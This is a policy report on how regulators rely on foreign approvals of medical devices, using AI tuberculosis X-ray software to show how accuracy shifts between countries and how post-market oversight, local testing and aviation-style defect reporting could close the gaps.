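A regulator that can't obtain another country's failure records may still accept that country's approval. IMDRF's 2026 playbook takes its definition of reliance from WHO's Good Reliance Practices. The definition covers assessments by other regulators and by trusted institutions, such as a certification body or WHO's prequalification programme.

In the TB example, A's regulator is the reference regulator and B's is the relying regulator. The form of reliance B chooses determines how much work A's approval saves B.

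### Three forms of reliance

IMDRF's playbook is advice that no regulator has to follow. It describes three forms, which a regulator can combine or use for different products.

| Form | What the relying regulator does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | Splits a task with other regulators and uses the joint result | Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) |
| Shortened review | Uses the foreign assessment and concentrates on local points | Singapore, Brazil |
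| Recognition | Accepts the foreign decision with little or no review | Australia, the EU's single market |

Under MDSAP, an approved auditing organisation inspects a manufacturer once, and several regulators use the report. The regulators choose the auditors together and check them every year. After a pilot from 2014 to 2016, the regulators concluded that one audit could meet the needs of several countries. Some regulators that do not help run the programme also use its reports in place of their own inspections.

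These audits cover how a company runs its quality system, including how it handles changes and complaints. An auditor might discover that complaints from B sit unread for months. But auditors do not test the software's accuracy, so they would not find that it misses 30% of TB cases in B.

Singapore offers a shortened review to devices that one of its listed reference regulators has already approved. The developer submits proof of the approval and a summary of the technical file, and the intended use must be essentially the same. Brazil's version, called "optimized review", requires the developer to submit the foreign approval and the instructions for use that the foreign regulator authorised. These instructions matter for TB software because they may specify a cut-off or the types of X-ray machine. Both countries can ask for more information, and both make the final decision themselves.

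Australian law lists the foreign regulators whose approvals a developer can use to support an application. Officials still audit some applications and can add conditions. A device's safety record in other countries can influence which applications they audit. *From Concept To Practice*, by the medical technology trade association APACMed, reports on a workshop that regulators held with the association in Bangkok in December 2025. Australia's regulator described cases in which it had accepted a foreign certificate but narrowed the intended use and required long-term data collection. Australia and the UK also have an agreement to accept some of each other's certificates.

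The EU goes further, letting a developer sell a device in all 27 member states once the device lawfully carries the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity.

Recognition makes sense only if the reference regulator assessed the product. In one of IMDRF's examples, a regulator recognises another country's approvals of moderate- and high-risk devices but not low-risk ones, because the other country exempts low-risk devices from registration.

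### The sameness test

All these routes assume that the product sold in B is the one that A assessed. Under WHO's rule, which APACMed quotes, the two products must have identical essential characteristics. The results of supporting studies and the conditions of use should also be the same, although the developer and the relying regulator can assess the effect of justified differences.

Brazil's regulator requires a device to have "essential characteristics identical to the one approved by the reference regulatory authority". These include the technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and study results. The specifications cover physical, chemical, mechanical, electrical and biological properties, which suit hardware better than software. They do not mention a trained model, a cut-off or the X-ray machine. WHO's phrase "conditions of use" could cover B's portable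 machines, so the same software might pass Brazil's test and fail WHO's.

Regulators at the Bangkok workshop described a simpler test: the relying regulator should assess a difference locally if it would change the basis for the reference regulator's decision. This is sensible, but the relying regulator has to know what that decision was based on. The test also leaves open whether AI software can stay "the same" when its accuracy depends on where people use it.

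The products must also remain the same in both countries after approval. If country A approves an update in March and country B approves it in December, their clinics will use different products under the same name for nine months.

### The UK's two routes

The UK accepts most medical devices based on a foreign assessment. More than 90% of the devices registered for use in Great Britain carry the EU's CE mark. *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (Law, 2026) reports that the government has shelved its plan to require a separate British approval for these devices by 2030.

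EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Great Britain will indefinitely accept devices that comply with the EU's current device regulations, without a British review before sale. The MHRA announced the decision on 21 October. Developers must still register their devices, follow British surveillance rules and, if they are based abroad, appoint a UK representative.

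Of the 1,056 responses to the government's consultation, 608 supported recognition for all these devices and 335 opposed it. Another 102 wanted to limit recognition to devices whose risk class under British rules is the same as, or lower than, their class under EU rules. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded opposed broad recognition. The government's response records concerns about safety oversight and accountability if no British body reviews the devices.

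The decision still needs legislation, which the MHRA wants Parliament to approve before 30 June 2028. Until then, the old time limits apply. For devices that meet current EU rules, the limit is 30 June 2030, according to a March 2026 MHRA presentation to IMDRF.

The UK is also preparing a route for devices that regulators in the United States, Canada or Australia have approved. An eligible device would receive a Certificate of International Reliance and would not need a UK mark, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The MHRA could impose extra conditions, limits or surveillance requirements where reasonable, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*.

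The UK first planned to exclude software that had passed the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which a developer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the US market. The government reversed this in July 2025, according to Burges Salmon. A British certificate for AI software could therefore be based on a US comparison with an older product.

This route is not open yet, and lawyers and consultants disagree about when it will be. DAC Beachcroft expected the government to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027. Trotter and Read, in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, expect the reliance route to start 18 months after adoption, probably in mid-2028. The government had apparently not adopted the regulations by early December 2026.

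### What duplicated approval costs

A developer that sells in ten countries may have to submit the same trials, technical file and quality records in each one, and officials in each may review them separately. Some of the work has to be local, such as checking labels in the local language and evidence about local clinics, but having another country's officials review the same hospital trial adds much less.

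Good measurements of how much time reliance saves are scarce. The only measured saving in IMDRF's workshop material is an industry figure. In slides from a March 2026 workshop, IMDRF (2026) reports that one manufacturer used reliance routes to cut its global approval time from 18 months to 8 during the Covid-19 pandemic. The slides do not name the company or the product. Regulators were under unusual pressure to act quickly during the pandemic, so reliance may not explain the whole ten-month reduction.

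The money saved is even less clear. The UK government expects recognition of the CE mark to reduce duplicated work and the risk of supply interruptions, but it gave no estimate of the savings. *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*, published by InnoScot Health, quotes the organisation's head of regulatory affairs, who calls duplication across two approval systems "unsustainable" but also gives no figures. InnoScot Health helps health workers turn ideas into products, so it has an interest in easier approval.

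Participants in Bangkok criticised regulators for counting agreements and approval routes, which they called "vanity metrics", instead of time saved for patients. A regulator could easily show the time saved by publishing the median review time, with and without reliance, for products in the same risk class. It should also publish how many products in each group later needed a corrective action, because faster approval is no benefit if more of the products fail.

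Repeating the approval process can also delay fixes. Suppose the developer releases a version of the TB software that works better with portable machines, and B takes six months to review it. B's 50 clinics see 1,000 people with TB a year. If the new version misses 10% of them instead of 30%, the clinics will miss about 100 more cases because of the delay. APACMed adds that developers become less willing to introduce updates in smaller markets when each update needs another review.

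### AI devices under two EU laws

A developer can face duplicate requirements within a single market. Under EU law, AI software that reads X-rays must meet both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules if a notified body has to assess it. Both laws cover risk management, technical documentation, quality systems and monitoring. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, advises developers to add the AI Act's requirements to their existing quality system and device file instead of creating separate ones. But the notified body must be competent to assess compliance with both laws, and Osborne Clarke describes a shortage of such bodies.

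Industry groups wanted AI medical devices to be regulated only under device law. The trade association MedTech Europe responded to the May 2026 agreement on the Digital Omnibus in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), objecting that industrial AI received an exemption but medical devices did not. AI medical devices therefore remain subject to both device law and the AI Act.

The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit specific AI Act requirements for products already covered by product-specific law that gives equivalent protection. The Council of the EU says the aim is to reduce duplication without lowering the level of protection. The Commission must adopt these limits by 2 August 2027. They can cover areas such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, but not the Act's articles on monitoring and incident reporting.

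A larger change may follow from the Commission's December 2025 proposal to make device law the main framework for AI devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent. Taylor Wessing still described this as a proposal in mid-2026.

Countries that rely on the CE mark will need to keep track of these changes. The AI Act's high-risk rules will reach medical devices in August 2028, but many products already on sale by then will be exempt. In 2029, B could therefore receive two TB products with the same mark, only one of which an assessor had checked against the Act. B's regulator should ask the developer which rules the assessment covered.

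Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a certification body in another country can do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The EU had apparently not concluded any such agreement for the AI Act by early December 2026. Its agreements that allow CE-marked devices into some other countries are a precedent.

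An agreement under Article 39 would not make country A's approval valid in the EU. A body in country A would have to assess the product against EU rules. The developer might save travel and translation costs but would not avoid the second assessment.

### When the reference regulator changes its mind

IMDRF advises relying regulators to work out how they will learn of later recalls, changes and withdrawals. These regulators must also decide whether a product stays eligible for reliance after it leaves the reference regulator's market. IMDRF leaves the answers to each regulator. Regulators in Bangkok called oversight after approval the "least mature" area of reliance.

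Many corrective actions come after other countries have had time to rely on an approval. A regulator that accepted every AI device in Ren and colleagues' study on the day the FDA authorised it would have needed to learn of all 43 recalls after accepting the devices. If it had waited 15 months after each authorisation, it would have known about roughly half of the recalls before accepting the devices, but its patients would also have waited 15 months for the 860 devices that developers did not recall.

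Suppose country A approves version 3 of the TB software in January 2026. In July 2026, country B relies on that approval to issue its own, valid for five years. In May 2028, hospitals in A report that the software misses too many TB cases in patients with HIV. A's regulator privately asks the developer for a new study. In November 2028, the regulator requires a human reader to check the X-rays of all patients with HIV, and in February 2029 the developer replaces version 3 in A.

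None of this changes B's approval. Unless someone tells B's regulator, version 3 could remain in use there without a human reader until July 2031, 32 months after A imposed its restriction. B's clinics would see almost 2,700 people with TB in that time. More of them would have HIV than in A, so the restriction matters more in B.

A's regulator may not know that B relied on its approval. According to IMDRF, a regulator can often rely on another regulator's work without that regulator's active participation, and does not always need an information-sharing agreement. In one of IMDRF's examples, a regulator needs no agreement because it recognises foreign approvals on condition that developers send it trend data every year. Working without an agreement is reasonable at the start, when B mainly needs to see the approval itself.

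But approvals are usually public, while a regulator's early doubts usually are not. Without an agreement, B can learn of some later events much more easily than others:

| Event in A | How B could learn of it | Why B might not |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A's public notices | The product has another name in B, or nobody checks |
| Confidential inquiry | The developer | B's approval does not require the developer to report inquiries |
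| Narrower approved use | A's public register or new instructions | The register may show only the current text, with no sign of a change |
| New software version | The developer | The developer sells it only in A |
| End of sales | A's register or the developer | The developer gives a commercial reason and does not mention a safety concern |

B can cover most of these cases through the conditions of its approval. It could require the developer to report any inquiry, restriction, recall, new version or withdrawal in A within ten days. The local representative should have the same duty, because the developer might go out of business. B should also email A's regulator to say that it has relied on the approval, so that A knows which countries to warn.

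Even with these conditions, B might not learn that A's officials have begun to doubt the software. The developer may not know this, or it may describe a formal inquiry as a routine question. B would need an agreement with A to discuss such doubts directly. In another of IMDRF's examples, two regulators discuss an agreement for this purpose.

When a product leaves A's market, B should immediately review its own approval rather than cancel it automatically. The developer may have left because the product sold too little or because it has a better version. Even a safety problem may call for a different response in B. A has enough radiologists to check the X-rays of patients with HIV, but B has few, and its clinics might miss more cases without the software than with it. The review should have a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and new clinics should not be allowed to install the software until it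 ends. If the developer does not explain its withdrawal, B should assume a safety reason until it has evidence of another.

### Scarce reviewers and shared mistakes

The best argument for reliance is that few countries have enough people who can assess medical AI. Suppose B has two reviewers who each work 200 days a year. If a full review takes 40 days, they can complete ten a year. If a shortened review takes ten days, they can complete 25 and have 150 days left for surveillance. Patients get useful products sooner, and the reviewers have time to organise the follow-up tests that would reveal the missed cases.

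Singapore's regulator says it has moved staff in this way, from duplicated reviews to surveillance and audits. In July 2025, the UK's MHRA described a similar plan, in which its own approval route would focus on innovative products new to the market, including medical AI, while reliance reduced duplicated costs elsewhere. But reliance only frees staff time, and a finance ministry could cut B's two reviewers to one instead of letting B move one to surveillance. B would then have faster approvals but no better surveillance.

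Critics can reply that reliance spreads mistakes. Suppose a full review has a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw. If five regulators reviewed the product independently, the chance that all five missed the flaw would be 1 in 100,000. If four of them accepted the fifth's decision instead, the chance would be 10%. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a design that regulators around the world accepted largely on one country's certification.

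Duplicated reviews are much less independent than this calculation assumes. All five regulators would read the same trials from the same developer, and repeating the review of A's hospital trials would not show how the software performs on portable machines in B's clinics. A small local test would add more than another full review. If each of the four relying regulators had an independent 30% chance of catching the flaw with a local test, the chance that all five missed it would fall from 10% to 2.4%. The other countries would benefit only if the regulator that found the flaw warned them.

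Some ways of choosing a reference regulator increase the risk of shared mistakes. IMDRF suggests that regulators consider how many others already rely on a candidate. Wide reliance may be a sign of quality, but it also means that one mistake reaches more countries. Chains of reliance also increase the risk. Thailand now relies on Singapore for some products, and Singapore shortens its reviews when it can use a foreign approval. A product could in principle have three approvals but only one full assessment. IMDRF lets each regulator decide whether to accept a decision that itself depended on reliance. B should require at least one full review and know who did it.

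Another objection is that reviewers who stop doing full assessments lose the ability to do them. Staff at Singapore's regulator worried about this. The regulator began with limited reliance on a few established regulators, and its reviewers kept checking selected parts of each file so that they could learn from the foreign assessments. Other countries now rely on Singapore. Australia also used reliance from the start, and APACMed cites both countries as proof that reliance does not weaken a regulator.

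That goes too far, because Singapore and Australia are rich countries that could afford to train reviewers anyway, and a workshop co-organised by an industry body is unlikely to feature a regulator that lost its skills. Their experience does show that reliance and expertise can grow together if reviewers keep doing some assessments themselves. Without that practice, B's regulator could still legally reject a product but might have nobody able to explain the reasons for rejecting it.

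Some governments also fear losing control, although the relying regulator legally makes the final decision and can end the arrangement. But B has real control only if it has its own evidence. The last question in IMDRF's checklist for choosing a reference regulator covers differences in patients and in where a device is used. For AI, B should ask about these differences first. It could accept A's review of the trials and a shared audit of the company, then run the software on its own test set of X-rays from portable machines before approving it. B would then know about the higher miss rate before any clinic used the software.

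## Why the same AI product can perform differently in a new country

A test on X-rays from B's portable machines would show B's regulator that the software misses more cases there, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause. Lowering the cut-off can make up for faint images, but it doesn't help a clinic whose laboratory fails to confirm the cases the software finds.

### Disease frequency

Suppose software flags 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people without it (its specificity). A positive result is then more likely to be correct where the disease is more common. The table shows the results for 1,000 people.

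| Share with the disease | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1% | 75% | 9 | 248 | 3.5% |

The software is the same in all three rows. The first row could be a chest clinic in A that doctors refer people to when they are already ill, and the second could be a screening tent in a village in B. In the third row, many villagers have scars from earlier lung disease, which the software wrongly flags as TB.

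In the tent, 11 of every 12 people the software flags are free of TB. This high share of false alarms is not in itself a field failure, though a nurse who moved there from the clinic might well conclude that the software had broken. B's regulator should work out the specificity before it reports a failure. The false alarms do cost money because they lead to more laboratory tests. The clinic in A needs about 1.4 tests for each case it confirms, the tent needs 12, and the village with many old scars needs 28 or 29.

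### Patient mix

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the patients. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays from 774 people in South Africa, 258 of whom had TB. At a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Indian product qXR correctly cleared 87.3% of people without TB who had never had the disease, but only 37.3% of those who had had it before.

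At those rates, a clinic's overall specificity depends on how many of its patients without TB have had it before. If 5% have, specificity is 0.95 × 87.3% + 0.05 × 37.3% = 84.8%. If 30% have, it is 72.3%.

The evidence on HIV is less clear. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of TB software, cites an analysis in which two products were 13.4 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV, while a third showed no clear difference. Qin and colleagues tested newer versions of the first two and found no statistically significant gap, but only 65 of their participants had both TB and HIV, so they could have missed a real one. HIV would in any case explain only part of B's 20-point drop in sensitivity. If half of B's TB patients had HIV and the software were 13.4 points less sensitive in them, overall sensitivity would fall by 6.7 points.

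Early disease is harder to see on an X-ray, whoever the patient is. In a rural South African study that Chen and colleagues describe, almost 80% of people with confirmed TB had no symptoms, and expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 out of 99 as normal. A product tested on hospital patients in A will therefore probably lose sensitivity when B uses it to screen people who feel well. Retraining may not recover all the lost sensitivity, because some of these X-rays show little to detect.

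A good overall score can hide a loss of performance in a new country. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, gives the example of software that looks for pancreatic cancer. Its overall accuracy was 0.997 and 0.999 in two Taiwanese test sets, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score in American patients was still high, at 0.920, but sensitivity for tumours smaller than 2 cm was 92.1% in Taiwan and 63.1% in the United States.

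### Equipment and image quality

*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) found that the type of X-ray equipment affected the performance of some products but not all. So B's portable machines may be the reason for the product's poor performance there, but neither the developer nor B can assume this or rule it out.

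Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, had an early trial in Thailand, outside the laboratory. It had already done very well on stored photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The software caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for human graders, and its specificity was only slightly lower, but the test included only images good enough to grade.

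A clinic cannot leave out photographs that are too dark or blurred. The nurse must take another or refer the patient to a specialist. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the software. They found that several conditions in and around the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work.

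A larger Thai study, published two years later, had more encouraging results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients who received the software's reading on the spot. The software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. A retina specialist checked every image, a safeguard that a country with few specialists could not sustain for long. The 31.5% of patients referred included people with unreadable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with retinal disease.

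### Working practice

Two clinics can get the same score from the software and act on it differently. Suppose a radiologist in A reads every X-ray after the software and catches half the cases it missed. Patients with TB in A then have a 5% chance of a missed diagnosis instead of 10%. B's clinics have no radiologist, so nobody corrects the software's misses there.

The quality of laboratory testing also differs between countries, and where it is weak, the software's correct alarms can look false. Chen and colleagues describe a study of people who shared a household with a TB patient, in which the routine test of one sputum sample found only seven of 23 cases. Of the people with a high score from the software and a negative routine test, more than 30% turned out to have TB after further samples or follow-up.

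Laboratory capacity also influences the cut-off, as it did in Manila. When Carnimeo and colleagues raised the cut-off there for the last time, the share of people referred because of their score fell from 32.6% to 24.7%, and the share of all those screened who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Some of the fall in the positive share may be missed TB, but nobody can tell without testing people with low scores.

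Staff may also change how they use the software. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for developers of AI medical devices, warns that users may come to rely on the software too much or start to dismiss it. These habits can take time to form, so a short trial may not reveal them.

### Language

Language can affect how clinics use X-ray software because the nurse has to read the instructions, even though the software does not process the patient's language. If a translation turns "do not use to rule out TB" into "not for use in TB", clinics may stop using a product that works.

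The risk is more direct when software processes text or speech. A program that reads laboratory reports could interpret "1,500" as fifteen hundred in a country where the comma is a decimal mark and the figure means one and a half. IMDRF gives a similar example of a hospital record system that labels its data fields differently from what the developer expected. It advises developers to check for this and correct it during installation.

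Devices built on a large language model need more than a corrected setting. IMDRF notes that general-purpose models have typically not been trained on data representative of a device's intended patients, and that their answers can depend on how a user words a question. Suppose a symptom checker recognises "coughing up blood" in English, but people in B usually describe this with a local idiom that it does not recognise. Translating the English test would not reveal the problem, because the translator would use the textbook phrase. The developer should collect the words that patients in B use.

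### Drift

Drift can affect one country alone. IMDRF lists changes in patients, in the data the software receives and in clinical practice among its causes.

Even success against a disease can cause drift. Qin and colleagues expect past TB to become a bigger problem for the software as more people survive the disease and live longer. Suppose B's programme halves the share of people with TB from 2% to 1%, while the growing number of survivors with scars lowers specificity from 90% to 85%. If sensitivity stays at 90%, the share of positive results that are correct falls from 16% to 6%, and B's nurses would see the software get worse as TB declines.

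A device that sends queries to another company's general-purpose model may also give different answers after that company updates the model, even if the device's own developer has changed nothing.

### Cut-offs that do not travel

Studies of TB software show how large these effects can be in combination. An earlier study had reported that version 7 of CAD4TB, the Dutch product used in Manila, caught 90% of cases at a cut-off of 50. Qin and colleagues found that the same cut-off would catch only 64.0% of cases in their South African sample, and they had to lower it to 3 to reach 90%. Their sample included only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so the software would probably miss more cases in the whole population.

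The maker's recommended cut-off may not suit a new country either. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR. They estimated that the recommended cut-off of 0.5 would catch 79.1% of TB cases, while a cut-off of 0.1 would catch 89.9% but produce about three times as many false alarms. They did not test people who scored below 0.1, and assumed that one in 1,000 of them had TB. If the true figure were three in 1,000, the two cut-offs would catch only 65.6% and 74.5%.

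An update can upset a cut-off that a programme has set with care. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of a South Korean product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Vietnam, 280 of whom had TB:

| Version and cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
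| Older version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| Newer version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| Newer version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

The newer version of the TB software gave higher scores to people with and without TB, although it was not worse. A programme that installed it and kept the old cut-off would do 570 more tests to find 17 more cases. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers say little about what changes between versions. TB software also keeps the same name after an update, whereas makers of laboratory tests usually rename an improved test.

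### Where accuracy carried over

An AI product does not always perform worse in a new country. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* (Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues, 2026) found that CAD4TB met the target accuracy for a TB screening test among people with suspected TB in five countries. Its specificity was 70.3% at a sensitivity of 90%, according to Chen and colleagues. A single cut-off worked acceptably for the group as a whole, although the researchers chose it using the same patients on whom they measured accuracy, which tends to overstate accuracy.

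*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared products in seven countries and found that several met the minimum target among people with a cough. Results varied by country and patient group. Setting a separate cut-off for each population reduced the differences, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, and people who had had TB before. These groups may need a different test as well as a different cut-off.

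The strongest evidence from routine use comes from Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which carries the EU's CE mark and has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked one photograph from each of 4,537 patients, chosen at random from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph. For severe disease, the software's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It rated four severe cases as moderate but still referred them, so it cleared nobody with severe disease. Only half of its positive results for severe disease were correct, because 3.7% of patients had it.

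These results are very good, but several of the researchers work for Google, and the study kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which may have removed the hardest cases. The developer had also trained the software partly on images from Indian hospitals, so India was less new to it than B is to the TB software.

The figures also leave out photographs that the software could not grade. The software rejected 20.9% of all photographs, while the human graders rejected 13.1%. Among people over 60, it rejected almost a third. Patients whose photographs were rejected went to a specialist, which is safe, but a country with few specialists would have to plan for these referrals.

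### How one product becomes several

These studies give countries good reason to adjust AI products, and IMDRF accepts that they will. Its draft describes two ways to do this where regulators approve. In customisation, a site chooses a setting, such as a cut-off, from a range the developer has already validated. In localisation, the developer retrains the model on local data, and each site then needs its own instructions and staff training.

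The draft is dated 7 April 2026 and is not binding on any regulator. IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* working-group page still listed it as current work in August.

Customisation changes only the cut-off of A's model, while localisation retrains it, which gives B a different model under the same brand. If all 50 of B's clinics retrained separately, B would have 50 models, each tuned on about 20 TB patients a year, far too few to show whether the retraining had helped. B should therefore allow one national model at most, or perhaps one for each type of X-ray machine.

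Products also diverge when regulators approve updates at different times, and a predetermined change control plan can widen the gap. The plan states in advance what the developer may change, how it will test each change and what result the new version must achieve. A regulator that approves the plan allows those updates without a new application. IMDRF suggests that such plans could cover customisation and localisation, but only in countries that offer them, and one country's approval does not bind another. If country A approves a plan with four updates a year and country B has no such procedure, B could be four versions behind after a year.

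A's test may not protect B's patients if B accepts every update that A's plan allows. Suppose the plan requires that sensitivity not fall on A's test set, where 95% of the X-rays from people with TB come from fixed machines and 5% from portable ones.

| Version | Sensitivity, fixed machines | Sensitivity, portable machines | Sensitivity, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 70% | 89.0% |
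| After the update | 92% | 60% | 90.4% |

The update passes, and patients in A benefit. B's clinics use only portable machines and see 1,000 people with TB each year, so the update would raise their annual missed cases from 300 to 400. B could accept the plan but require each update to pass on B's own test set too. Running stored images through the software might take a day, far less time than a new review would.

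### What would have to be the same

Whether an AI product passes the sameness test depends on what B compares:

| What is identical in A and B | What B can take from A | What B still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | Checks of security and basic functions | Whether a retrained model is accurate |
| Code and model version | Trial results for patients and machines like A's | Which cut-off suits B |
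| Code, model version and cut-off | The same trial results, at the cut-off A's trials used | Whether accuracy holds in B's clinics |
| Measured accuracy | Nothing directly, since the evidence comes from B | Whether accuracy will last |

B's clinics use the same code, model and cut-off as A's, so they meet the strictest technical version of the test. They still miss 30% of cases, compared with 10% in A. Lowering B's cut-off to 30 would give its patients the same chance of a diagnosis as A's, but a rule that the product must stay exactly the same would forbid the change.

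Measured accuracy is closer to what patients need, but it is a poor way to define a product. It varies between clinics and over time, and it depends partly on B's X-ray machines, which the developer does not control. A regulator also couldn't use it to tell whether a warning from another country concerned the same software.

If B wants to rely on A's review, it should therefore require the same code and model version, but let the cut-off vary within the range the developer has validated. B should separately require the product to reach a minimum accuracy there. If the developer retrains the model, B can still use A's review of the company's methods, but it needs new evidence of accuracy.

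### Testing before use

A local test can be small if B is looking for a large problem. Suppose B runs the software on X-rays from 50 people with confirmed TB and investigates if it misses ten or more of them. Software that misses 30% of cases would trigger an investigation 96% of the time, and software that misses 10% would do so by chance only 2.5% of the time. Detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 15% would take about 250 people with TB. Qin and colleagues calculated that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points would take at least 138.

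Finding these people is the expensive part. If 2% of those screened have TB, B would have to give laboratory tests to 2,500 people to find 50 cases. Stored X-rays from patients already in treatment are much cheaper, but these patients often have more advanced disease, so the software would look better than it is. B could start with stored images and reject any product that fails even on those.

IMDRF accepts that clinical evidence from one country may sometimes be used in another if the two have documented similarities in patients, disease and medical practice. The second country could then run a smaller test. Country B could not justify relying on country A's trials in this way, because it uses portable machines and has a higher rate of HIV.

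In a silent trial, clinics run the software on real patients while staff work as usual and do not see its output. This can reveal rejected images, lost connections and mislabelled data before anyone depends on the software. It cannot show whether nurses will trust the score too much. It also creates an ethical problem in B, where few radiologists are available to read the images independently. If the software flags someone the clinic sent home, somebody ought to follow up, so an independent team should review the results every day.

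The same method works for updates. Chen and colleagues recommend running the new version alongside the old one, resetting the cut-off, checking that the laboratory can handle the workload and being able to return to the old version. They acknowledge that poorer programmes may only be able to record versions, count referrals and occasionally test people whom the software cleared.

### Evidence after the sale

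B can estimate its missed cases without testing everyone. In the ten clinics of the follow-up study, the software cleared 8,880 of the 10,000 people screened. Suppose B tests a random tenth of those cleared and finds six with TB. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 60 missed cases, or 30% of all TB cases in the group, but with so few cases found, the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 48%. That is enough to show that the software performs worse than in A, but not to judge a small improvement. B would get a more precise estimate for the same money if it tested more of the people just below the cut-off and fewer with very low scores, then weighted the results to account for the uneven sampling.

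India's monitoring has a similar limit. Brant and colleagues describe quarterly samples of about 400 images, which would each contain about 13 severe cases at the rate they found. Even if sensitivity fell from 97% to 90%, the software would miss only one or two severe cases per sample. The samples became informative when the researchers combined several years of data, but by then an early decline would have affected many patients.

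Results can be compared only if the product is identified. Every incident report and monitoring table should give the versions, the cut-off and the date of any local retraining. IMDRF suggests that the unique device identifier can be used to trace versions, and that developers find another auditable identifier where a country does not use it. A code that stays the same after local retraining would not be enough. Without these details, a reader could attribute the newer version's results in Vietnam to a sudden software fault when the cause was an old cut-off.

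The strongest remedy is to let reliance continue only while B receives local monitoring results. B's approval could require the developer to report each year on accuracy, rejected images and referrals, separately for each version and type of machine. IMDRF advises developers to decide in advance which results will prompt an investigation. B could also set its own threshold, such as a miss rate above 15%, based on enough cases to rule out chance.

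This condition could harm patients if B enforced it automatically, because a developer that earns little in B might leave the market to avoid the cost. The developer depends on clinics for the laboratory results, so it should not lose its approval because a health ministry failed to send them. B could share the cost and have its TB programme calculate the miss rate from logs the developer supplies. If a report is late, B could bar new installations while it reviews the product's approval, as it would after a withdrawal in A.

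## How aviation and road-vehicle regulators handle failures abroad

In the TB example, country B had to write its own conditions to make sure it heard about restrictions and recalls in country A. Aviation regulators settled much of this by treaty. Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs international civil aviation, divides responsibility for an aircraft's safety between the State of Design, which oversees the company that designed the aircraft, and the State of Registry, where the owner registered it. For a Boeing aircraft registered in Indonesia, these are the United States and Indonesia.

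### Reports to the designer's country, fixes to everyone else

The US Federal Aviation Administration wrote its *Model Civil Aviation Regulations* (2022) as a template for countries that don't certify aircraft designs themselves. The regulations show how Annex 8 works for an importing country. When such a country registers an aircraft, its authority notifies the State of Design and asks for every airworthiness directive on that type. These directives are compulsory instructions, such as to inspect a part or change a procedure. The importing authority then applies each directive to its own aircraft, and nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply.

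The treaty system gives importing countries slightly more freedom than the template does. According to the *Airworthiness Manual* (2014) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the State of Registry must either adopt the information it receives or assess it and take appropriate action.

Defect reports go from the importing country to the State of Design. Under the FAA's template, operators of aircraft over 5,700 kg have three days to report any failure on a long list, which includes false fire warnings and the loss of more than one airspeed or altitude instrument. They give the aircraft's serial number and identify the part. The importing country's authority forwards every report on receipt, and the operator also informs the company responsible for the design. If the importing country issues its own directive, it sends that to the State of Design too.

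Under similar rules, A's regulator in the TB example would have known from the start that B's clinics used the software. It would also have received reports of B's 60 missed cases, whether or not the developer thought them reportable. When A required a human reader for patients with HIV, B's regulator would have had to consider the same restriction, so version 3 could not have stayed in use for another 32 months merely because nobody told B.

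The system depends on every country trusting the State of Design to put safety first. A paper submitted to the ICAO Assembly warns that political and economic interests can affect safety and asks all states to acknowledge the State of Design's mandatory information.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

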